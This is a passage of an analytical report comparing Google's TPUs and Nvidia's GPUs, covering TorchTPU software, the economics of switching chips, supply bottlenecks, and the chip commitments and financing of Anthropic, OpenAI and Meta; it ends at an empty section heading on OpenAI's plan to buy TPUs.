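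智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google tested its training software on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips and reached at best 52% utilisation, with Qwen3-8B. That is well above the 30% rule of thumb for Nvidia's GPUs. But Qwen3-8B is a small model that uses all its weights for every token, so a customer training a large mixture-of-experts model would probably get lower utilisation.

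Both vLLM and SGLang now work with TorchTPU. In the November agent results from Shan and colleagues, Ironwood ran Muse Spark Open with SGLang and the other three models with vLLM. Four models is a big improvement on the one in September, but still far from Nvidia's coverage. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that even a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks to optimise.

### What Google keeps closed

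TorchTPU is open source, and so are many of Google's Pallas kernels. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues criticised Google for keeping other important parts closed:

- the XLA compiler for TPUs
- the runtime, which loads compiled programs and runs them on the chip
- the networking libraries
- MegaScale, which coordinates training across several TPU systems

Both ordinary and advanced users were reportedly frustrated because they could not find out why their code failed. TorchTPU is a layer on top of the compiler and the runtime, so its release does not let engineers look inside either.

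Nvidia's customers also depend on software they cannot change. Shan and colleagues report that a simple driver feature for PyTorch had been stuck in Nvidia's internal legal review for three months. CUDA's advantage here is that it has many more users, so someone else has probably already run into the same problem and found a way around it.

### Switching as a fixed cost

A company can compare the cost of moving its software with what it will save on chips:

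payback time = cost of moving the software / (yearly saving on chips − yearly cost of upkeep)

The two buyers in the table are hypothetical: one would otherwise use 64 B200s and the other 100,000. Both pay SemiAnalysis' estimated hourly costs of $1.73 for a B200 and $1.21 for a purchased Ironwood, and after tuning, an Ironwood does as much work as a B200. Each Ironwood therefore saves 52 cents an hour, or about $4,555 a year in constant use. For both buyers, an engineer costs $40,000 a month, including overheads.

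| | Small buyer | Very large buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 64 | 100,000 |
| Yearly saving on chips | $292,000 | $456 million |
| Moving the software | 12 engineer-months ($480,000) | 600 engineer-months ($24 million) |
| Yearly upkeep | 6 engineer-months ($240,000) | 600 engineer-months ($24 million) |
| Yearly saving after upkeep | $52,000 | $432 million |
| Payback time | 9.3 years | about 3 weeks |

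The amounts of work are assumptions. For comparison, specialists spent hundreds of hours, or at least a couple of engineer-months, tuning Qwen3.5 for the September test, whereas the small buyer's engineers would be learning as they went.

The small buyer is better off staying with Nvidia. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. With the same engineering costs, the buyer would need about 80 chips to break even over four years if it saved 30% on each chip, and about 240 if it saved 10%. The 10% saving is probably more realistic, since small customers tend to rent their chips and have little power to negotiate.

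For the very large buyer, engineers' salaries hardly matter. Each month of delay costs it $38 million in lost savings, more than the whole cost of moving the software. Its Ironwoods cost about $1.06 billion a year, so making them 1% more productive is worth $10.6 million, enough to pay 22 engineers. For the small buyer, the same improvement is worth less than a week of one engineer's time. This explains why large AI labs employ people to write kernels. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for an engineer to optimise its leading models on TPUs, according to *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？* (刘, 2026).

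TorchTPU could change the result for small buyers. Suppose it cuts the work to three engineer-months for the move and one engineer-month a year for upkeep. If Ironwood still matches the B200's speed, the small buyer gets its money back in about six months. If the lack of tuning leaves Ironwood at 80% of the B200's speed, the buyer needs 80 Ironwoods instead of 64, and payback takes about a year and a half. At 70%, there is no saving.

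AI could reduce the cost further. Сизов reports that, alongside TorchTPU, Google released AI agents that help developers move programs to TPUs and fix errors. Small buyers would gain the most, because engineering makes up so much of their cost. But Nvidia also uses agents to tune its software, so cheaper engineering may improve GPU performance too.

### One platform for every model

Nvidia argues that its platform is the only one that runs every AI model everywhere. A company that buys GPUs can try a new model on the day it comes out, move its work to another cloud, or rent out chips it no longer needs. The calculation above does not include the value of this flexibility.

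The usual reply is that most spending goes on a few model designs. A lab that spends billions of dollars running its own models needs excellent TPU software only for those models, and it can keep some GPUs for experiments. *TorchTPU*, a set of conference slides (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), calls mixed fleets "the new standard" and presents PyTorch as the common layer that lets developers write a model once and run it on whichever chip suits the job.

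This reply is good as long as model designs stay the same. Qwen3.5 replaced some of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a newer type of layer that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. Google's engineers had to write new kernels for it and then improve them several times. Nvidia's argument is much stronger for a company that serves whichever open model its customers ask for next, because that company can't plan for such changes the way a lab that designs its own models can.

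## Availability and supply

A company that decides to switch to TPUs may still have to wait for them. In October 2026, Pichai said it would be "incredibly difficult" for a new customer to get computing capacity for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. Nvidia's GPUs are scarce too, but many more companies sell them, and Nvidia doesn't keep most of them for its own products.

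### From the factory to a running chip

An accelerator passes through several companies before it does any useful work:

1. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors for both Google and Nvidia on thin discs of silicon called wafers.
2. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM.
3. TSMC and a few other companies mount the processors and the memory side by side on a shared base, a step known as advanced packaging.
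4. Server manufacturers build the packages into boards and racks, with host processors, network links and cooling.
5. The owner installs the racks in a building that has enough electricity.

The scarcest input limits how many chips a company can run. If Google could get packaging for 1 million TPUs, memory for 900,000 and powered buildings for 600,000, it could run only 600,000, and ordering more wafers would not raise that number.

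Most of the evidence suggests that electricity is the main limit on supply. Patel and colleagues named it as Google's main bottleneck in November 2025. Google described the same problem at an industry conference in Taiwan in September 2026, when it explained how it links up to a million TPUs across several data centres (Lin, 2026, *Research Insight*). Some of Nvidia's customers have a similar problem. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that even companies that have GPUs sometimes lack the power to run them, and that a global shortage of high-end GPUs is raising costs.

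龙 reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Pichai spoke in the October interview of more than 2,000 inputs, including power, memory and electricians, any of which could hold up the rest. Google is also bringing out new chips faster than before, and Peddie (2026) points out in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that it has to coordinate memory, packaging, racks and suppliers quickly enough to turn those designs into working capacity.

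A shortage of memory would probably hurt Google more than Nvidia. A TPU 8i has as much HBM as a Rubin GPU but is much slower, so Google has to buy much more memory for the same amount of computing. But the two chips use different generations of HBM, and a shortage might not affect both generations equally.

### How many chips each company makes

*Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports a forecast that implies a current volume of about 2.9 million TPUs. If the new chips draw as much power as Ironwood, about 1,085 watts each, 8.8 million of them would need about 9.5 gigawatts. Anthropic's order of up to a million TPUs was for well over one gigawatt. Even if TSMC could make all the chips, Google and its customers would have to find a lot of electricity for the forecast to come true.

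Nvidia's revenue gives a very rough estimate of how many GPUs it sells. Nvidia advertises a GB200 NVL72 as a $5 million investment, which is about $69,000 per GPU, including a share of the rack. At that price, its data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026 would equal about 1.3 million GPUs, or 5 million a year. The real number could be quite different, because Nvidia also sells cheaper servers and separate networking equipment. Nvidia expected $20 billion of Rubin sales in one quarter. If each GPU cost $100,000 with its share of the rack, that would be 200,000 GPUs, or about 2,800 racks.

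Google could soon be making more accelerator chips than Nvidia does now. But 8.8 million eighth-generation TPUs would together have the same peak dense FP4 throughput as 2.5 to 3.2 million Rubin GPUs, depending on the mix of TPU 8i and 8t.

Alphabet is spending heavily to expand. It raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and expects a significant increase in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article.

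### Lead times and rents

Money spent now will not relieve the shortage for some time. EconoTimes reports that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so the capacity it had in October 2026 depended on decisions Pichai made in 2024. According to 龙, Pichai said in an interview that the boom in AI agents had not happened even a year earlier. He thought every company in the industry would now like twice the capacity it had planned.

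The investor Ben Horowitz said on a podcast that, according to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cloud computing capacity was sold out until 2028. When the interviewer asked Pichai about this claim, he called it reasonable. Jassy's remark is third-hand, but Pichai's agreement makes it more credible.

Customers who already have capacity tend to keep it for a long time, because five-year commitments make up most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* that Google Cloud had a $514 billion backlog of signed business in July. That is about five years of revenue at the second-quarter rate, although the backlog also includes software and other services. Existing customers were also using over 50% more than they had committed to, which leaves less capacity for new customers.

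A shortage also weakens the link between a chip's cost and its rental price. SemiAnalysis' estimate of Google's cost per Ironwood chip fell by about a fifth between November 2025 and July 2026, but a company that has to turn customers away has little reason to pass on such a saving.

### The ways to get a TPU

Until 2026, almost every outside customer rented TPUs from Google Cloud. The table lists the main routes now.

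| Route | When | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from Google Cloud | since 2018 | Ironwood and Trillium are available. In mid-November 2026, the eighth generation was still "coming soon". |
| Systems in the customer's own data centre | announced in April 2026, first deliveries in the second quarter | Google has not named the first buyers. |
| Neoclouds such as Fluidstack | before the Oracle deal | Google sells TPUs to the neocloud, which runs them for its customers. |
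| Joint venture with Blackstone | under way by July 2026 | It puts TPUs in data centres outside Google's own. |
| Renting from Oracle | from 2027 | Capacity will grow over several years. |

The terms of most of these deals are private. Ghoshal reports that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, did not describe the commercial arrangements when she announced the first deliveries in July. The best available price estimate is Patel and colleagues' figure of about $25,000 per Ironwood for Anthropic's purchase, but Anthropic's order was far larger than most companies could place.

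Oracle (2026) announced its agreement with Google on 27 October. Oracle's cloud will be the first very large one other than Google's to offer TPUs. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* reports that the companies have not disclosed the price, the capacity or the TPU models, but Parekh, citing Oracle's announcement, names the TPU 8t and 8i. According to a report by The Information, summarised in 龙's *OpenAI拟采购谷歌TPU芯片，英伟达主导地位遭受挑战*, Oracle is buying the chips outright, and large customers it shares with Google will use them.

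On Alphabet's October earnings call, Kurian named Oracle and Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider, among the other companies that will offer TPU systems (Haranas). Some customers can also lease systems through Broadcom, as Anthropic does.

These routes help large companies much more than small ones. A small company can rent a few chips from Google Cloud, but TPU systems are built from racks of 64 chips. Oracle may eventually rent TPUs to small customers too, although its first TPU users will apparently be large.

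### Nvidia's many sellers

Many more companies offer Nvidia's GPUs than Google's TPUs. By December 2026, at least five cloud companies were renting out Rubin or preparing to. All of them offer Blackwell, as do many smaller neoclouds. Server makers such as Dell, HPE and Supermicro also sell systems with as few as eight GPUs to companies that want their own.

A year before announcing its TPU service, Oracle (2025) introduced a system that connects hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs across several data centres. The TPU service would need years of growth to reach that size.

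Many clouds sell access to Nvidia's GPUs, but they all depend on Nvidia's output. If Nvidia is sold out, a customer who tries several clouds may find them all waiting for the same racks. Having many sellers still improves the odds of finding spare capacity, for example after another customer cancels an order. It also protects customers from depending on one cloud's priorities, which is a real concern with TPUs.

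### Gemini comes first

On the July earnings call, Pichai said Google first allocates the TPUs it needs to stay at the frontier of AI development. After that, Google Cloud uses most of its TPUs and GPUs to serve Google's own models and services, such as Gemini Enterprise. For customers who want the bare hardware, Google is increasingly looking for ways to put TPUs in other companies' data centres, and Pichai gave the Blackstone project as an example.

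In October, Pichai said Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" because DeepMind has first claim on its computing capacity. Google had also leased capacity for short periods to help some of its cloud customers. Pichai did not say how much revenue Google was giving up or how many customers this affected.

These statements are fairly convincing because they don't make Google Cloud look like a reliable supplier, and Pichai had said much the same in April.

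The policy is awkward for companies that compete with Gemini, including Anthropic, one of the largest TPU customers. If they train on rented TPUs, they depend on a rival that would benefit if they ran short of chips. A contract offers some protection, because Google considers existing commitments when it plans cloud capacity. A company that has no contract yet, or that suddenly needs more chips than it ordered, has much less protection.

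Nvidia can also favour some customers over others when chips are short. But it doesn't run a chatbot business that needs most of its chips, so an AI lab has less reason to worry that Nvidia will keep them for a competing product.

Google sells TPUs to other companies despite its own lack of computing capacity, probably because what it lacks is mostly powered buildings. In the earlier example, Google could get memory for 900,000 TPUs but had room for only 600,000. It could sell the other 300,000 to companies with their own buildings without taking any capacity from Gemini. The buyers would also pay for the hardware, which is useful while Alphabet's free cash flow is negative.

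This would stop working if wafers or memory became the bottleneck, because each TPU Google sold would then be one it could have used itself. In July, Pichai said Google would increase TPU sales in line with demand, but "commensurate with the constraints that exist" and with what it needs for its own model development.

### Do Nvidia's investments keep TPUs out of neoclouds?

Neoclouds could be an important market for TPUs because they have buildings, power and experience with AI customers. But many depend on Nvidia for more than chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank that backstops these companies and the demand for their services. The sum in the headline is nearly twice Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

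CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that until April 2032, Nvidia would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave usually borrow heavily to buy GPUs, and lenders worry that customers will leave before the loans are repaid. A backstop like Nvidia's reduces the lenders' risk, so the neocloud can borrow more or pay less interest.

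Patel and colleagues argued in November 2025 that neoclouds backed by Nvidia have a strong incentive to keep rival chips out of their data centres. Even if no contract forbids TPUs, a neocloud that expects to need more money from Nvidia, or early deliveries of its next chip, may not want to risk upsetting the company.

It is hard to show how much that incentive affects what neoclouds buy. Before Google began selling TPUs to other data-centre operators, neoclouds could not buy them. Most neocloud customers also have software written for CUDA, so a neocloud with no ties to Nvidia might still have chosen GPUs.

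Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI are better documented, although OpenAI is an AI lab and not a neocloud. According to 龙, Huang acted quickly after The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun using TPUs, and Nvidia and OpenAI reached a new agreement. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to back the financing of a data centre that OpenAI is planning in Ohio, with over $100 billion of credit. The site will use only Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia does use its financial strength to win whole sites. But about two months later, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, so Nvidia's support for one site evidently did not stop OpenAI from considering other suppliers for other sites. A small neocloud has much less bargaining power than OpenAI and might be more cautious.

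In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers that did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever is best for them. This doesn't really answer the concern about neoclouds, because a company that is free to choose can still be afraid of losing its main backer. France's competition authority had raised that issue more directly in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, which expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave.

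Google has stepped up its efforts to win over neoclouds that built their businesses around Nvidia, according to a July 2026 report (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*). Like Nvidia, Google also uses financial support. According to Patel and colleagues, it promised to step in if Fluidstack could not pay the rent on its data centres. A large TPU order from CoreWeave or another Nvidia-backed company would be good evidence that Nvidia's money doesn't keep rivals out.

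### What purchases reveal in a shortage

When Google and Nvidia can both sell everything they make, their market shares mainly reflect how much each produces. Suppose half of all buyers would prefer TPUs at current prices, but Google can supply only a fifth of the market. Nvidia would still have 80% of sales, and a survey of purchases would greatly overstate customers' preference for its GPUs.

A simple calculation shows how a buyer can choose the chip it considers worse value. Suppose a company is planning for the next five years. It can buy B200s today or wait a year for Ironwoods that do the same amount of work. SemiAnalysis estimates the cost at $1.73 an hour for a B200 and $1.21 for an Ironwood. If the company earns R dollars from each hour of computing, the two choices are equally profitable when:

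5 × (R − 1.73) = 4 × (R − 1.21)

This gives R = $3.81, so a company that earns $5 an hour should buy the B200, even though an Ironwood would be 30% cheaper to run. If the wait were only six months, the company would have to earn more than $6.41 an hour to justify buying the B200. Companies with the most valuable work have the strongest reason to take whatever is available first, and they also tend to place the largest orders.

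Purchases can also exaggerate customers' preference for TPUs, because a company that can't get enough GPUs may buy TPUs without preferring them. Oracle, for example, may be adding TPUs because its customers asked for them, because it wants a better price from Nvidia, or because it can't get enough GPUs to fill its buildings.

Orders for delivery several years ahead are better evidence of which chips customers prefer than purchases of chips available now. A company that signs a contract in 2026 for computing capacity in 2029 has more freedom to choose, since both suppliers still have time to build the capacity. Prices can also show a preference. If customers keep paying more for the same amount of work on Nvidia's chips when TPUs are available on the same date, they probably value something else about Nvidia's chips, such as the software.

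## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have bought, and on what terms

Anthropic has publicly committed more money to TPUs than any other company outside Google. It has signed leases worth about $161 billion, and its spending on TPUs could eventually exceed $400 billion. Meta serves AI models on TPUs, reportedly in its own data centres, but has not said how many TPUs it has. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy some TPUs, after a trial in 2025 that may have helped it get a discount from Nvidia. All three also use Nvidia's GPUs.

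A company might buy TPUs because it thinks they are the better chip for its work, or because it wants a second supplier in case the first runs short or raises its prices. Or it might mainly want a discount from Nvidia, or funding, since chip suppliers now invest in their customers and lend to them. The terms of the deals help to tell these motives apart.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that buying some of them and renting the rest would cost Anthropic about $52 billion.

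A much larger agreement followed on 6 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and Broadcom would supply "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027. About 3.5 gigawatts will come through Broadcom, according to *S&C Advises Broadcom on 3.5GW TPU-Based AI Compute Collaboration* (2026), a notice from Broadcom's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell. At Ironwood's roughly 1,085 watts per chip, that would power about 3.2 million chips, though newer chips may draw more. Anthropic's access to the capacity depends on its continued commercial performance, according to a Broadcom filing reported by Particle News.

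Anthropic disclosed many of the sums in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it first published in October 2026 and then amended several times. The table shows the largest commitments. The Broadcom and SpaceXAI figures are from October, the Microsoft figure is from the final version, and the others are from November.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
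|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion | five-year leases | not known |
| Google Cloud | TPUs and possibly others | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Google and others | TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | not known |
| Amazon | mainly Trainium | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
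| Microsoft | probably Nvidia GPUs | at least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If it used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, for example, it would normally still have to pay the other $21.3 billion. However, the cloud companies have to build the capacity first. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the minimums become revenue only as the clouds deliver the capacity.

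### How $121 billion and $400 billion fit together

The $121.3 billion is the least that Anthropic must pay Google for cloud capacity by July 2033. The $400 billion comes from Parekh, who added up everything in the October prospectus that could involve TPUs, including money that goes to other companies:

- $161.2 billion for leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
- $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, the minimum at that time
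- $125 billion to $150 billion for the TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver from 2028

This adds up to between $401 billion and $426 billion. A week later, Anthropic raised the Google Cloud minimum to $121.3 billion, which brings the total to between $408 billion and $433 billion.

Of this, Anthropic's signed commitments to TPUs come to between $161 billion, if none of the Google Cloud money is for TPUs, and $283 billion, if all of it is. Anthropic has not said how much of that money is for TPUs, and Google also rents out Nvidia's GPUs. Both figures exclude the amount for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations because it depends on prices and on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

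In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed commitments totaling $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. TPUs account for 18% to 32% of that. Parekh put their share at about half, but of a smaller total, close to $800 billion. Adding the estimate for 2028 to 2031 to both the TPU figure and the $895.4 billion raises the share to between 28% and 41%.

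The Broadcom figure also varies between sources. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the rent under Anthropic's main lease with Broadcom at about $125.2 billion over five years. The additional $36 billion in the larger figure is probably for other leases or interest.

### Anthropic's Trainium and Nvidia capacity

When Anthropic announced the April TPU agreement, it said Amazon was still its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Anthropic has also signed up for as much as 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to InterCapital. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the same figure, 5 gigawatts, for the new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. Measured by power, Anthropic has therefore committed to about as much capacity on Amazon's chips as on Google's.

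Anthropic's largest source of Nvidia GPUs is SpaceXAI, which owns the Colossus data centres. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, probably in December 2026. The contracts run into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the headline figure of $120.5 billion.

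Anthropic's firm commitments to Nvidia's chips are therefore much smaller than they look. Including the $47.2 billion for Microsoft, they total about $69 billion, less than half the value of the Broadcom leases alone. That total excludes smaller deals, such as one with CoreWeave that Cape Fear Advisors puts at a reported $6.8 billion in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The difference in terms suggests that Anthropic rented many of its GPUs because it could get them quickly. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Anthropic's coding agent and other products surprised the company in 2026, and that it scrambled to find capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that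 this spending was one of the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million.

The SpaceXAI contracts probably account for much of that spending. If so, the premium Anthropic paid for Nvidia's chips doesn't necessarily mean it preferred them. Anthropic may not have chosen the short terms either, since SpaceXAI develops its own models and might want its GPUs back.

### Why Anthropic uses several chips

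Anthropic said in April that using Trainium, TPUs and GPUs lets it "match workloads to the chips best suited for them", which gives customers better performance and "greater resilience". By this account, Anthropic prefers particular chips for at least some workloads, and also uses several kinds so that it doesn't depend on one.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that decides which chips, including AMD's GPUs, and which clouds should run each workload. According to the prospectus, this keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It also strengthens Anthropic's position in negotiations, because suppliers know that Anthropic can move work elsewhere.

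Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Renting TPUs only from Google Cloud would give Anthropic little protection against that, so under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide and manage the buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the equipment inside. Google cannot easily take back chips that are in another company's building and on a five-year lease.

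Other evidence supports the view that Anthropic buys TPUs because it prefers them. Ibarra and colleagues say Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training, and most of its computing budget goes to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A company that only wanted a backup supplier would be unlikely to rely on it for such important work.

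The long contracts also suggest a preference for TPUs, because Anthropic committed to paying for them well into the 2030s when it could have spent the money on more GPUs. But it made similar commitments to Amazon, whose Trainium chips, like TPUs, seem to be cheaper than Blackwell for the same work. Anthropic may therefore have placed these orders more to avoid paying Nvidia's margin than because it prefers Google's design.

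Anthropic's decision to order TPUs is better evidence of which chips it prefers than its future use of them will be. Once it owes Google $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the TPUs, it will run work on them even if another chip turns out to be better.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. It bought another $10.0 billion when Anthropic went public in November and now owns 13.4% of the company. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes on general matters. At the offer price of $83 a share, the stake is worth about $147 billion, more than the minimum Anthropic has to pay Google Cloud by 2033.

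The investment could be a hidden discount if Google paid more for the shares than they were worth. That does not seem to have happened in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and six other suppliers, including Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, had bought a total of $26.0 billion of shares at the same price as the public. Nvidia also invested $10.0 billion, so Google's investment can hardly explain why Anthropic would choose TPUs over GPUs.

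Google's earlier financing may have mattered more. The March agreement also let Anthropic ask for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, depending partly on revenue targets and on conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies. Google's purchase in November used up half of that amount (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Zinner also notes that the contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

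Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, slightly more than Google does, and has tied its investment more closely to its own business. It has offered to invest up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as it delivers chips and Anthropic puts them to use. The Amazon and AMD deals reward Anthropic directly for using the supplier's capacity, whereas Anthropic can meet Google's revenue targets using any company's chips.

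The stake also gives Google a reason to keep Anthropic supplied, even though the two companies compete. A 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would be worth about $15 billion to Google, nearly as much as Google receives each year from the minimum cloud payments. Google seems to take its commitments to customers seriously. In *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google's TPU chips alongside Nvidia*, Constantin (2026) writes that Google's researchers have had to queue for TPUs because the company has promised so many to customers.

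### Broadcom's loans and guarantees

Broadcom designs TPUs with Google, leases them to Anthropic and helps to finance the leases. Its revenue depends heavily on Anthropic. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

Under a March 2026 agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of rent, about a third of the total under the main lease, in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay this rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports an interest rate of 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, a $1 billion note would grow to $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ = $1.56 billion at 9%,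 or about $1.90 billion at 13%.

Those are high rates for a company with as much cash as Anthropic, so the notes look more like an emergency reserve than an incentive to choose TPUs.

A second arrangement brings in outside lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, which works like this:

1. A company created for the purpose borrows about $36 billion from investors.
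2. It uses the money to buy TPUs and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's rent pays back the investors.
4. If the chips lose more value than expected, Broadcom covers part of the loss for investors who hold the safer notes.

Cape Fear Advisors puts the debt at about $35 billion and says Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Investors can rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's, so they should accept a lower interest rate. Each percentage point cut from the rate on the $29 billion saves $290 million a year. In August 2026, Forkast put the total debt from such deals at $71 billion, which seems to include a second deal of about $36 billion that was still being prepared.

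Broadcom takes on a serious risk. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might struggle to pay its rent just as used TPUs were losing value. Broadcom could then lose a major customer and have to pay that customer's lenders.

This financing probably helped Anthropic order more TPUs, and sooner, than it could have afforded alone. It explains less well why Anthropic chose TPUs, since Nvidia also backs its customers' borrowing. Anthropic needs the help less now. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and kept about $117 billion from the share sales in November, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September. Any large TPU order from now on will therefore be better evidence that it prefers TPUs.

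Nvidia's investment in Anthropic also fits the bargaining reading. In November 2025, the month after Anthropic announced its order of up to a million TPUs, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. As part of the deal, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia may have been responding to the TPU order, but it was investing in many AI companies at the time, so the timing is only weak evidence of that.

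### OpenAI's TPU trial and its Nvidia discount

In June 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs. According to Constantin, OpenAI said soon afterwards that it had no active plans to use them in its products. OpenAI's new agreement with Nvidia came after that.

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips before it had deployed any TPUs. Both reports could be true if OpenAI had rented only enough TPUs for a trial.

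Nvidia might agree to such a discount because the sale would still be profitable. Patel and colleagues estimate that a system Nvidia sells for $100 costs it about $25 to make, so Nvidia would still earn $45 after a 30% discount. If OpenAI bought TPUs instead, Nvidia would lose that profit unless it could sell the system to someone else. In a severe shortage it probably could, at full price, so OpenAI's threat works best when Nvidia worries about losing an important customer for good.

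The 30% is uncertain because nobody outside the two companies knows what Nvidia would have charged if TPUs had not existed. OpenAI is also such a large customer that it would expect a discount anyway, and it could threaten to buy from AMD or make its own chips.

Parekh writes that Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and any estimate of OpenAI's discount from Nvidia has to keep that investment separate. Suppose Nvidia sells OpenAI servers for $100 billion and buys $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. OpenAI then spends only $70 billion of its own cash, but it has given up shares in return. If those shares are worth $30 billion, OpenAI has raised money without getting a discount.

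If the estimate is roughly right, the trial was worth far more to OpenAI than the work the TPUs did. A 30% discount would also make OpenAI's purchases harder to interpret, because it would remove most of Ironwood's cost advantage over the B200. OpenAI may have stayed with Nvidia in 2025 because competition from TPUs had made GPUs cheaper.

### OpenAI's commitments to Nvidia

By August 2026, OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030, according to a blog post by Huang that 龙 cites. Spread evenly, that is about $136 billion a year, or 38% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Some of the money will probably go to cloud companies that rent the servers to OpenAI rather than to Nvidia.

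The commitment is larger than all of Anthropic's possible spending on TPUs. It is strong evidence that OpenAI expects to keep using Nvidia's chips for most of its work. But the figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive, who has an interest in making the commitment sound firm, and the terms are much less clear than those in Anthropic's prospectus. If OpenAI can cancel or delay parts of the commitment, as Anthropic can with SpaceXAI, the firm amount could be much smaller.

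Nvidia promised more than $100 billion of credit support for OpenAI's Ohio data centre. This might never cost Nvidia anything, because it pays only if the borrowers default, but it could still lower the interest rate on the debt. A cut of two percentage points on $100 billion, for example, would save OpenAI or its partners $2 billion a year.

Nvidia's support for OpenAI is similar to Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic, but more than three times as large. In both cases, a chip supplier uses its own credit to help an AI lab order more than lenders would otherwise finance. OpenAI's choice of GPUs in Ohio therefore shows that it liked the combination of Nvidia's chips and credit support, and it might have chosen differently if Google had offered the same support.

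### OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs

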